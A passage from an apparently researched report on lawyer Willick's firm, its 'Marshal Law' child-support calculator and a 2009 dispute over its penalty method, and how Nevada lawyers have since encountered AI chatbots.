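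### Computers and AI after 1986

The firm has produced at least one program that applies legal rules, "Marshal Law", which calculates the interest and penalties on unpaid child support. In 2009 an unsigned entry on the firm's blog, where Riccio and other attorneys also posted, defended the program after a family judge had preferred the state welfare agency's method. The dispute was about support that had gone unpaid for more than about two years. The agency's system added a penalty once for each missed payment, while Marshal Law kept adding penalties as time passed.

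The entry called the judge's conclusion "simply wrong" and said an appeal was under way. It also said the judge had misunderstood a program setting that let users choose whether a new payment went toward the current month or the oldest debt. The firm would change the program if the Supreme Court or the legislature sided with the judge.

Marshal Law is a calculator that can be built without AI, but if the person who wrote it misread the law, a lawyer who copies its figure into a court filing is in much the same position as the doctor who relies on a program with a bad dosage rule.

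This search found no statement by Willick about AI itself after 1986. His professional profiles and the firm's 2009 blog posts contain none. The posts cover computing mainly through Marshal Law and a colleague's warning about what *World of Warcraft* does to marriages. The 2023 testimony and the descriptions of his book and courses don't mention AI. Web searches under his name turn up one item on AI, the original magazine article, *Artificial Intelligence* (1983). A later comment could well exist in the newsletters and articles on the firm's website or in newspaper archives, which this search did not cover.

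Nevada's family lawyers have since encountered AI. In the Nevada Lawyer's *President's Message* (2023), the president of the State Bar, who is not Willick, described asking a chatbot for a legal brief on ending a parent's rights to a child and receiving a draft in less than two minutes. The message discusses AI as a tool for professionals, as Willick's 1986 article did, rather than as a possible legal person.
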